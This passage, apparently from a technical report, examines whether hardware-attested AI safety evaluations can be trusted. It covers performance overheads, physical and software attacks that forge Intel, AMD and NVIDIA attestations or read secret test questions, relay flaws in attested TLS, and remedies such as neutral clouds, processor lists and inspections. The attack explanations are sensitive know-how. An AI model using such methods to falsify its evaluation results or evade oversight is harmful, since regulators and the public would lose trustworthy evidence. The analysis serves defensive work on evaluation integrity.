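A 17-minute hash of a 1 TB model leaves all eight GPUs idle, which uses 2.2 GPU-hours. Attestation adds little to this. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a CVM and one GPU, although their verifier was on the same server and skipped some checks. *Proof of Cloud* reports that the processor's part alone took about 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud and 1.1 seconds on a self-managed server. Even if checking eight GPUs over the internet took 30 seconds, it would use less than 0.1 GPU-hours.

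| | Normal mode | 3% loss | 35% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 1,000 GPU-hours | 1,031 | 1,538 |
| Hashing the model | None | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Attestation | None | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 GPU-hours | 1,033 | 1,541 |
| Time on eight GPUs | 5.2 days | 5.4 days | 8.0 days |

At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the protected run would cost about $130 extra with good software and $2,160 extra with unsuitable software. The difference would easily pay for a few hours of an engineer's time to configure the server. Even a ten-minute CVM startup would add only 1.3 GPU-hours.

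Hashing takes a larger share of the time in short tests. If the whole evaluation took one hour on the same server, hashing would add 28% to the GPU time, far more than the 3% loss of throughput. An evaluator could reduce the time spent hashing by running several tests after loading the model once, as long as the certificate covered all of them. Splitting the 1,000 GPU-hours into 100 separate jobs would increase it, because hashing the model 100 times would use about 220 GPU-hours.

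### When speed is still an obstacle

For a model that fits on one server, performance is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested evaluation. A 35% loss would mostly be due to the developer's choice of software. Even that loss would be acceptable for many safety tests, which use far less computing than training the model did.

Some evaluations would still be noticeably slower. Recording a model's internal activity was 33% slower in Pour Demain's trial. Retraining a model to look for hidden capabilities would be slowed more than questioning it. Asad and Grunseid report that training takes 10% to 13% longer, or 24% longer with a more compact number format, and Tinfoil reports an effect of 18% to 32% on training throughput.

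These training slowdowns are much smaller than early estimates suggested. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one model. NVIDIA had not yet released suitable drivers, so the researchers imitated the encryption of the links between GPUs with their own GPU programs. Their figures are a poor guide to performance on Blackwell, which encrypts those links itself.

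Models too large for one server are the hardest case, because confidential mode blocks the direct route by which GPUs in different servers normally exchange data. The data must instead pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for protected H100 machines, versus 40 GB per second without protection. Asad and Grunseid describe the same restriction on Blackwell but did not measure its effect. A developer whose model needs several servers could therefore reasonably object that nobody has shown an attested evaluation would run at an acceptable speed.

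## Physical attacks that produced forged attestations

Every certificate described so far can be trusted only if the machine's operator cannot extract the signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They then signed attestation reports for software that had no hardware protection, and the reports passed verification. A developer that runs an evaluation on its own servers could in principle do the same and certify a test that never took place.

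### How TEE.fail obtained the key

The attack, named TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A developer with its own data centre has the access and control that an ordinary cloud customer lacks.

In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the server and exposes the signals passing between memory and processor. They recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for testing electronics. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, which suggested that the attack required a well-funded laboratory. Chuang and colleagues bought parts on second-hand marketplaces and assembled them with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

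The processor encrypts what it writes to protected memory, so an interposer captures only encrypted data. But server chips from Intel and AMD encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an observer sees 7f3a, then b20c, then 7f3a again. The observer can't decrypt these values but can tell that the first and last are the same. An observer who learns that 7f3a means "yes" can recognise every later "yes" at that address. A program that calculates with a secret key handles many values that depend on the key, and an observer who recognises enough of them can work out the key.

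On Intel servers, one small program certifies every key that signs a TDX report. It runs in SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. Chuang and colleagues extracted this program's key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to fully trusted systems. They could then certify signing keys they had made themselves and use them to sign any report they liked, on any computer.

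According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes. One of the forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected it. But reference values are usually public, so a forger could copy them into the report.

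The results on AMD's processors were less severe. The researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a CVM, but not the key that AMD's hardware uses to sign attestation reports. An operator could still use the same weakness to steal other secrets from a CVM, such as the key that protects an evaluator's test questions.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also bypassed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They attacked dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX machines, and two applications that used it, one of which was a front end for a language model. Users who checked the attestation would have seen valid evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA, although the applications ran without protection. The NVIDIA evidence was genuine, but it came from a GPU in a different computer.

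In an honest run, the CVM sets up an encrypted session with its GPU, and the CPU's report shows that trustworthy software did so. A forged CPU report can describe that software even if it never ran, so the forger only needs a genuine GPU somewhere to answer the verifier's challenge. Putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's report doesn't prevent this relay attack, because the forger writes the CPU's report and can include any GPU's report in it.

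The GPU's report has no field identifying the CPU beside it, so the link between the two chips depends entirely on the CPU's signature. An evaluation that checks both chips is therefore only as trustworthy as the CPU's key.

### What a forger could certify

In the earlier worked example, a verifier made eight checks before accepting that a model had scored 14% on a biology test. A developer with a stolen Intel key and access to genuine GPUs could pass all eight without running the test.

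| Part of the claim | Evidence in an honest run | What the forger does |
|---|---|---|
| Harness E | Launch and runtime measurements | Copies the reference values |
| Dataset D and settings C | Hashes on the signed list | Copies the agreed hashes |
| Model M | Hash of the weights on the list | Copies the hash published before the test |
| Result R | Hash of the result on the list | Invents a score and hashes it |
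| Time T | The verifier's challenge | Includes the challenge, which shows only when the report was signed |

The verifier would still know that the developer had committed to a set of weights and that genuine GPUs had answered the challenge, but neither fact is evidence of how the model performs.

Keeping the questions locked until the machine has attested itself does not prevent this, because a forged report would unlock them too. The developer could read all 2,000 questions, write plausible wrong answers and train its next model on the rest of the material. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on the test network of a blockchain called Secret Network. They joined it with a forged Intel report and received a secret meant only for attested machines.

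### The attacks before and after

The Secret Network demonstration was part of WireTap, an attack that several of the same researchers disclosed on 30 September 2025. WireTap also recorded memory traffic and extracted an SGX key, but from servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) compares it with Battering RAM, an attack disclosed at about the same time by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Battering RAM's interposer cost less than $50 and could both observe and change what the processor read. The researchers used it to read and alter SGX memory and to falsify the attestation of AMD CVMs.

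TEE.fail extended the problem to TDX and to DDR5, the memory in current servers, but it could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down to do so. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes an attack that alters the contents of DDR5 memory at full speed, using parts that cost $159. Its interposer drops selected writes, leaving the old data in memory. The processor then reads that data as if it were new, because the encryption does not show how recent the data is.

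DDRop can produce a false attestation without stealing a key. The attackers start a CVM with any software they choose and overwrite its launch measurement with that of an approved system. Intel's firmware then signs the false measurement. In an evaluation, a developer could start a doctored loader that the report would identify as the approved one, and that loader could supply the rest of the evidence. Revoking stolen keys would not prevent this, because the signature is genuine.

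In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues also switched someone else's CVM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings. The CVM's attestation showed no change. A developer hosting an evaluator's test could use this attack to read the questions, and the debug check would still pass.

Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack needs only software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get physical access through a technician, a tampered delivery or a government order. A developer testing its own model in its own building would already have that access.

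### Physical attacks and the makers' promises

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM in October 2025 by pointing to a 2021 document that had already excluded such attacks. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws (Intel, 2025). Intel kept this position for newer processors in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigation. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks, as described earlier.

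Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. A verifier therefore has no patch to require, and an attestation report looks the same whether or not someone has fitted an interposer.

AMD sometimes fixes a flaw used in a physical attack, even when it considers the attack out of scope. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a flaw that might have let attackers run their own code on its security processor, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD could correct this flaw in machines already in use because it was in the firmware.

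*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. This is reasonable if the server is in a well-run cloud data centre. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to the Ritual engineer's post. An outsider would struggle to reach a server, and an insider would probably need help from colleagues, any of whom might report the attempt.

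Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Chuang and colleagues point out that many people use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. When a safety evaluation runs on the developer's own servers, the guards who control physical access work for the developer, so the excluded attacks include those by the party under examination.

Attestation on a developer's own hardware still has some value. It catches honest mistakes, and an interposer is much harder to explain away than a spreadsheet error. Deliberate fraud would also require several skilled employees to take part and keep quiet. That may be enough assurance for a voluntary report, but not for a regulator deciding whether to permit the release of a dangerous model, because the developer would have a great deal to gain and the equipment costs less than a laptop.

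### Running the test on somebody else's machine

The simplest remedy, suggested by Imamura, is to run the evaluation in a neutral cloud, where the developer has no physical access to the hardware. This requires paying the normal rental price and doing the work of moving the model. The developer also has to send its weights to another company's data center, and everyone has to trust that company and its staff.

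*Proof of Cloud* assumes that a cloud provider would lose more from reputational damage than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This assumption is persuasive for most customers, but weaker if the provider has invested in the developer or depends on it for much of its revenue. An evaluator should therefore check for such ties before choosing a cloud.

The evaluator could also run the test on its own machines, which would remove the developer's opportunity to cheat. But the evaluator could use the same attacks to steal the weights or forge a bad result. A developer is unlikely to accept that risk for its most valuable model, though it might if a government institute with strong security ran the test.

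Repeating the test under two operators makes fraud harder, because one honest operator can expose a false result if the scores differ by more than chance would explain. But every extra machine is another place from which the weights and questions could leak, as with Schnabl and colleagues' idea of using several kinds of TEE.

### Lists of approved processors

Every Intel and AMD server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or the accompanying certificates. A verifier can reject any processor that is not on an approved list. This works even if the forger has stolen an Intel key, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so a key taken from an unlisted server cannot be used to impersonate a listed server in a guarded building.

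*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a tool that lets any organisation sign certificates for the processors it manages. Checking a certificate adds about five milliseconds to attestation and needs no extra hardware. The organisation can withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai works for Acompany, which publishes the tool.

Intel has developed a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, but Sakurai reads AMD's documents to mean that only cloud companies can use it.

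The software costs almost nothing, but the owner has to keep the list of processors accurate as it buys, moves and sells machines. The verifier then trusts whoever signs the list. A developer that signs its own list is only vouching for itself, so the signature has to come from a cloud company, an evaluator or an inspector who controls access to the machines.

A processor on the list is also unsafe if someone stole its key before it was added. Sakurai suggests that owners reset a machine's attestation data when they install it. On Intel servers, a factory reset creates a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply.

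### Proof of location

A list shows only who claims to own a processor. For stronger evidence, *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component whose certificate the cloud provider issues. A forger with Intel's key would still lack this second signature. The TPM and the confidential virtual machine (CVM) measure some of the same software, and the verifier checks that their measurements match.

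The researchers built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's signature, which hardly matter in an evaluation. The integration work is a bigger drawback, and the method does not yet work with AMD's CVMs because they lack the runtime registers it uses. The method also exposes the verifier to flaws in TPMs, some of which attackers have exploited without physical access.

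Even this evidence depends on the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an approved machine from the building. With Intel's system, the machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations identified the cloud they came from, but those from Google's ordinary CVMs did not. Google publishes its start-up firmware, so the engineer could run it in a basement and produce an attestation that looked as if it came from Google. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie attestations to its own machines.

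### Inspectors and seals

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that run or use TEEs, check in person which processor is in which building and record the match in a shared register. Each new entry needs a majority vote. The measures Sakurai lists also include tamper-evident radio tags. The Ritual engineer objects that visiting every processor doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for a blockchain with thousands of machines, but a safety evaluation may need only one server.

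Inspection could suit a developer that refuses to let its weights leave its premises. An inspector would open the server, look for interposers, reset the server's attestation identity and seal the case. Without the reset, the developer could use a key it had stolen before the inspection. The seal would have to stay intact until the hardware had signed the result, because fitting an interposer takes only minutes.

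A tampered memory module might look normal, so it would be safer for the inspector to bring new modules from an ordinary supplier. This would probably take a few days of skilled work for each evaluation, and the developer would have to let outsiders handle its equipment. The public would have to trust the inspector, the seal and the supplier of the memory. Two inspectors with different interests, perhaps one from a regulator and one from a rival developer, would be harder to bribe or deceive than one.

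### Encryption that does not repeat itself

A lasting solution requires memory encryption that encrypts the same data differently each time and lets the processor detect old data. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had both protections, but Intel dropped them from its server chips when it increased protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Restoring them at that scale would require new processors and would probably slow memory down, and the verifier would still have to trust the chip maker.

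Intel's recent server processors have an optional cryptographic integrity mode that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also stopped DDRop from switching another party's CVM into debug mode. But De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the launch measurement of their own CVM in this mode, which is the attack a cheating developer would want. The mode is therefore better at protecting an evaluator's questions than at ensuring that the reported score is true.

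Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX after the Diamond Rapids generation of server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The program that TEE.fail attacked runs in SGX, so Intel will have to move the program's key elsewhere. If Intel moves the key inside the processor, a memory interposer might no longer be able to reach it. DDRop would still be a threat because it doesn't need the key.

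The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research programme, has the more ambitious aim of developing open chips that outsiders can inspect, with keys that come from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing such a chip tends to destroy the key. These chips would reduce the need to trust Intel, AMD or a cloud company, but the work on the signing chip alone will take four years.

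## Remote attacks, side channels and unpatched machines

Some attacks on attestation don't require physical access to the server. An attacker who controls the software around a confidential virtual machine (CVM), or the network in front of it, can sometimes steal a signing key, interfere with a run or read its secrets. Seals and inspections don't stop these attacks. Running the test in a neutral cloud still helps, because most of them require control of the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, and the cloud company would control it instead of the developer.

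### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Before an evaluator uploads secret questions, its software has to check that the connection leads to the protected machine. Most systems use TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. In attested TLS, the protected machine also sends an attestation report, often during the handshake.

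In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection and found that none prevents a relay attack. In the simplest method, the report includes a random number that the client has just sent. An attacker in the middle forwards the number to a genuine protected machine and passes that machine's report back to the client. The client accepts the report and sends its data to the attacker.

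Other methods put the server's public key in the report, alone or with other values. The attacker then also needs the matching private key. That key might leak through a software bug, or the operator might already have it because the machine received it from outside at start-up.

All seven methods fail because the machine produces its report before the handshake has created the key that will encrypt the client's data, so the report can't include anything derived from that key. The researchers, led by Sardar at TU Dresden, confirmed the attacks with ProVerif, a program that checks protocols much as Tamarin does. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) had already warned more generally that a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own.

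The public catalogue entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI, a system for running AI in CVMs. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on AMD and Intel processors. According to the entry, the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but the attack is complex and requires the connection's private key, so an ordinary eavesdropper could not carry it out.

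*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists other affected systems, including Edgeless Systems' Contrast, several Privasys products and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The consortium archived its prototype in July 2026, and Privasys changed its method in September. At that point the researchers still considered Contrast and Meta's Private Processing vulnerable. Meta had by then added the server's public key to its method, which makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

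Some advisories on their list describe simpler mistakes. For example, Cocos AI could accept an AMD report whose custom data field was empty. In an attested evaluation, that field holds the hash of a list that includes the model and the score, so a verifier with the same bug might accept a certificate with no signed evidence about either.

### Reading a certificate and sending a secret

The relay flaw does little harm to someone reading a finished certificate. The processor has signed the hashes of the model, test and result together, so it doesn't matter which connection delivered them. An attacker who relays the certificate can delay or withhold it, but can't change the result it certifies.

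This protection covers only what the processor signed. In the Gemini trials, AVERI's staff judged answers they received over a connection. If a similar trial relied on a vulnerable connection, an attacker could intercept the answers and change them before anyone judged them.

The party sending secret weights or questions risks much more. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads the client's data and then forwards it to the legitimate service. In an evaluation, such an attacker could copy all 2,000 questions while the test ran normally, and the evaluator would still receive a valid certificate.

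An attacker can also divert a connection to a different machine that runs the same approved software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found this weakness in designs that replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns what software is running but not whose server it is on. Sakurai points out that diversion is dangerous mainly when it leads to a machine the attacker can physically open, and argues that checking which organisation owns the machine would prevent this.

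### Repairs to the connection

The most direct repair is to attest after the handshake, when the final key exists and the report can include a value derived from it. The IETF draft standard *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) takes this approach. It belongs to the SEAT working group, whose charter forbids changes to TLS's existing messages and calls for formal analysis while the group writes the standard. That analysis should catch this kind of flaw earlier than last time.

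The group has not fully settled on this approach. One draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn by its writers in July 2026, but another combines early attestation with a later check. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later check may stop relay attacks, and argue that the early attestation then only adds complexity.

Two other repairs would suit existing systems. Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary session key came from inside the CVM. It holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds and requires no changes to the application. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends attesting the machine first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and building the connection from that secret. He works for Anjuna, which sells this approach. The approach is sensible, but the sender still needs a safe way to deliver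 the first secret, usually by encrypting it with a key that only the protected machine can use.

The same precaution works for an evaluation. If the evaluator encrypts the questions with a public key that the CVM created and attested, as in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, an attacker who relays the files gets only encrypted data. The software has to create the private key inside the CVM and keep it there.

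### Stealing a signing key with software

TEE.fail required equipment attached to the server's memory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation signatures. They attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware. Each layer of firmware has a security version number from 0 to 255. The chip makes its signing key by repeatedly hashing a root secret, and newer firmware receives a value that has been hashed fewer times. In simplified form, firmware with version 200 receives the secret after 55 hashes, and firmware with version 150 receives it after 105. Hashing the first value 50 more times produces the second. Because hashes cannot be reversed, an attacker who breaks version 150 should be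 unable to sign a report as version 200.

The root secret defeats this protection, because anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin obtained it in two stages:

1. They installed old firmware and used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor.
2. That code could not read the fuses that store the root secret, but it could write to them. A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 and never back. The researchers set one bit to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether the signing key had changed. If it had, the bit was originally 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits revealed the secret.

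They also found a quicker method, in which the attacker registers their own firmware-signing key in the chip and loads firmware labelled version 255. This firmware receives the equivalent of the root secret.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack that the company fixed in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because that stage depends on the first. The 2021 fix does little to protect a verifier, because an operator can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and then sign reports that show the newest version. Unless the operator has no reason to cheat, a verifier would be safer refusing certificates from Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

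A second signature from a TPM, as in *Proof of Cloud*, might not catch such a forgery either. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a timing flaw in standard TPM code that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify TPM attestation keys. A verifier who uses both signatures has to track patches for both of the systems that produce them.

### Changing a run from outside

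An operator who can alter a CVM's memory can forge a result without the signing key. If the operator changes the score before it enters the list, the genuine hardware will sign the false result. Several attacks published in 2026 let a malicious host alter CVM memory on AMD servers.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) exploits the network that carries data between parts of the processor. The server's start-up firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, helps configure this network. The researchers altered the firmware so that some of the security processor's writes never reached memory. This left the table that records which memory belongs to which CVM incomplete, so the host could read and write memory that should have been off limits. The attack also let them forge attestation reports and turn on debug mode without the CVM's owner noticing.

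The attack worked every time and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers told AMD about it in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. AMD has issued patches for the affected generations, from Zen 3 to Zen 5.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses a different weakness to turn on debug mode in a CVM that has already passed attestation. The attack makes the security processor read outdated data from memory while the main processor holds newer data in its cache. In an evaluation, the operator could wait until the verifier had accepted the machine and then edit the model's answers. Checking the debug setting at the start of the run would not reveal this. AMD accepted that the attack was within its threat model and issued an advisory.

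The StackWarp attack exploits a fault in how AMD processors track a program's place in memory, which lets a malicious host redirect a program inside a CVM. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers used it to recover a private key, get past password prompts and run code with the operating system's full privileges. An attacker with those privileges could replace the loader after the hardware had measured it. AMD released updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the attack became public. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack depends on simultaneous multithreading, which lets two streams of instructions share a processor core. An evaluator could ask the operator to turn it off, which would slow the CPU but barely affect the GPU.

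Fewer of these results concern Intel, but that is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde could study the AMD network they attacked because AMD publishes more of its code. They considered studying Intel's equivalent, but gave up because the checks on it are proprietary and undocumented. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists two attacks on TDX from 2024, Heckler and TDXdown. Heckler sends a CVM unexpected interrupts, which make a processor pause its current work. TDXdown lets the host follow a CVM's execution instruction by instruction.

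### Reading the questions and the weights

TDXRay is the attack with the clearest consequences for a secret test. According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google used it to reconstruct users' prompts word for word from an encrypted TDX machine. They watched which parts of the processor's cache the tokenizer used and worked out the words from the pattern, without breaking the encryption.

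An evaluation harness tokenizes every question on the CPU, so a developer that hosts the test could use the same method to read the questions. The certificate would still be accurate, but the questions would be useless for testing the next model. The evaluator could reduce the risk by tokenizing the questions before uploading them. The CVM would still have to turn the model's answers back into text for scoring, and those answers might reveal much about the questions. A better solution would be a tokenizer that uses memory the same way for every text, but it would probably be slower.

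AMD's *Extracting VM Secrets through Power Side Channels on AMD SEV-ES and SEV-SNP* describes PowerHooK, an attack that recovers parts of an encryption key from a processor's own power readings. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities and notes that it requires access to the interface that reports power use.

#### What is known about GPUs

No published attack appears to have recovered a model's weights or an evaluation's questions from an H100-class GPU in confidential mode. Researchers have used timing on ordinary GPUs to infer what other programs were doing, but those results don't carry over directly, because confidential mode gives the host less access to the GPU and an evaluation normally runs alone on the chip.

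The closest result on a protected H100 comes from the IBM and Ohio State team, which found that the timing of transfers reveals their approximate size. NVIDIA excludes side channels from its threat model, so a verifier can't treat the lack of published attacks as a guarantee of security. An attacker may also not need to attack the GPU, because the questions first pass through the CPU, where TDXRay works.

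### How a report shows that a machine is patched

An attestation report includes the version of the firmware that was running, and the verifier decides which versions to accept. AMD's reports give separate security version numbers for the security processor's boot software, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. The signing key changes with these numbers, so AMD's certificate service issues a different certificate for each combination. Intel's checking service summarizes the patch level as a status such as "UpToDate". NVIDIA's GPU evidence includes the driver and firmware versions.

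A verifier that checks only version numbers can miss an unpatched machine. When AMD fixed the flaw in its security processor in December 2025, it left the boot software's version number unchanged on Milan servers. The attestation report instead shows the fix as a single bit in a separate field. AMD didn't publish its notice until August 2026, so for eight months most verifiers had no reason to check that bit.

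Patches also take time to reach servers. AMD (2026) sends its fixes to server manufacturers and tells customers to ask them for an update. A chip maker that immediately stopped trusting unpatched machines would cut off many honest customers, so it has a reason to wait. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2022 study, *SGX.Fail*, which found that vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public.

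Researchers usually keep a flaw secret while the chip maker prepares a fix, which adds to the delay. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, describe another software attack that forges AMD attestations and turns on debug mode. They reported it to AMD on 26 September 2025 and published it on 12 May 2026, so for more than seven months verifiers did not know that attestation reports from affected machines might be false.

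An evaluator could be stricter than the chip maker by requiring the latest firmware on the day of the test, checking the fields that show individual fixes, and refusing processors with unpatchable flaws. This might take an engineer a few hours for a single server.

### Certificates from before a flaw was found

Suppose a developer ran the biology test on its own AMD server in March 2026, and the certificate for its 14% result passed all eight checks. BreakFAST became public two months later. If the developer's staff had discovered the attack independently before then, they could have used it to falsify the certificate. No one could tell from the certificate whether they had.

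The right response depends on what the flaw endangers and on who controlled the host.

| Flaw found after the test | What the certificate is still worth | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| An operator could steal the signing key | Little, if the developer had the machine | Repeat the test on other hardware |
| The host could alter the run | Depends on who controlled the host | Repeat the test if the developer did; otherwise note the risk |
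| The host could read memory | The score still stands | Replace the questions, and warn the owner of the weights |

A stolen key also makes dates unreliable. A forger could sign a report today and include a challenge from last year, making the report appear to predate the theft. The verifier can prevent this by placing the certificate's hash in an independent public log. An entry from March 2026 shows that the certificate existed by then. It doesn't prove that the run was honest, but only someone who could have exploited the flaw by March could have forged the certificate.

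Certificates should come with the full attestation report, including firmware versions and processor identifiers, even if most readers want only the score. When researchers announce a new flaw, a regulator could then search for the certificates it affects. If an affected model is already on sale, the regulator could ask for a new test within, say, a month. Withdrawing the old result immediately would punish honest developers for a hardware fault.

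### The signatures themselves

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve method, according to Shen and Qin, and CyberInsider reports that Intel's attestation keys use it too. NVIDIA's reports also use conventional signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break ECDSA, and standards bodies have published "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one.

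The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect attestation signatures. The two companies say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

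If ECDSA signatures turned out to be forgeable, this would be worse than any attack on a single chip. A forger could imitate any processor without owning it, including those on an approved list in a guarded building. Old certificates would keep some value only if an independent record showed that they existed before anyone exploited the weakness.

It is unclear when Intel, AMD and NVIDIA will move their attestation reports to post-quantum signatures. The change would require new certificates and firmware, and perhaps new chips. Until then, a verifier can add its own post-quantum signature to each certificate it accepts and log the result. This would stop anyone from later forging an old certificate and claiming the verifier had approved it, but it would not strengthen the chip's own signature.

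## Which AI chips can attest a run, and which ones frontier developers use

An attested evaluation needs an AI chip that can prove its identity and state to an outsider. The main chips that can do this are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 onwards. Many frontier models run on chips that cannot. A developer that uses other chips can still have its model tested on an NVIDIA server, but it must first adapt the model, and somebody must check that the adapted version is still the committed model.

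### NVIDIA's GPUs by generation

The A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, has no confidential mode. NVIDIA describes its successor, the H100, as the first confidential-computing GPU. The H200 has more memory and the same protections. NVIDIA (2025) also lists supported firmware for the H800 and H20, the versions it made for the Chinese market.

| Chip | Own attestation | Protection of its memory | Links between GPUs | Largest protected group | Cloud availability |
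|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | None | None | Unencrypted | None | Common, but without protection |
| H100, H200 | Yes, with public checking tools | Firewall, no encryption | Unencrypted | 8 GPUs | H100 on Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Yes, with public checking tools | Firewall; no documented encryption | Encrypted | 8 GPUs | Varies by provider |
| GB300 racks (Blackwell) | Support announced in October 2026 | As for the B300 | Encryption built into the GPUs | Unclear | Announced by Google Cloud |
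| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Announced by NVIDIA | Announced by NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Just entering service |

The cloud provider matters as much as the chip, because it has to offer machines with confidential mode turned on. Sina names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds that support NVIDIA's system. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* adds IBM Cloud, Lambda, Vultr and others. According to NVIDIA, Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, which began on Apple's own chips, to NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud. An evaluator looking for a neutral host therefore has several providers to choose from, but would need to confirm which GPUs each one offers in confidential mode.

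Not all Blackwell chips can attest a run. The GB10, a small Blackwell chip for desktop computers, lacks confidential mode, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

The GPU also needs a suitable CPU, which *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies as an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. GB300 racks use NVIDIA's own Grace processors, which have neither. NVIDIA announced support for these racks on the day it launched Confidential Bare Metal, an option that requires trusting the tenant's own host software. An evaluator offered a GB300 rack should therefore ask whether it can run a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

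### Whether Blackwell encrypts its own memory

Sources disagree about whether the GPU memory holding the weights is encrypted during a run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that this memory stays unencrypted and that only data sent over links to other chips is encrypted.

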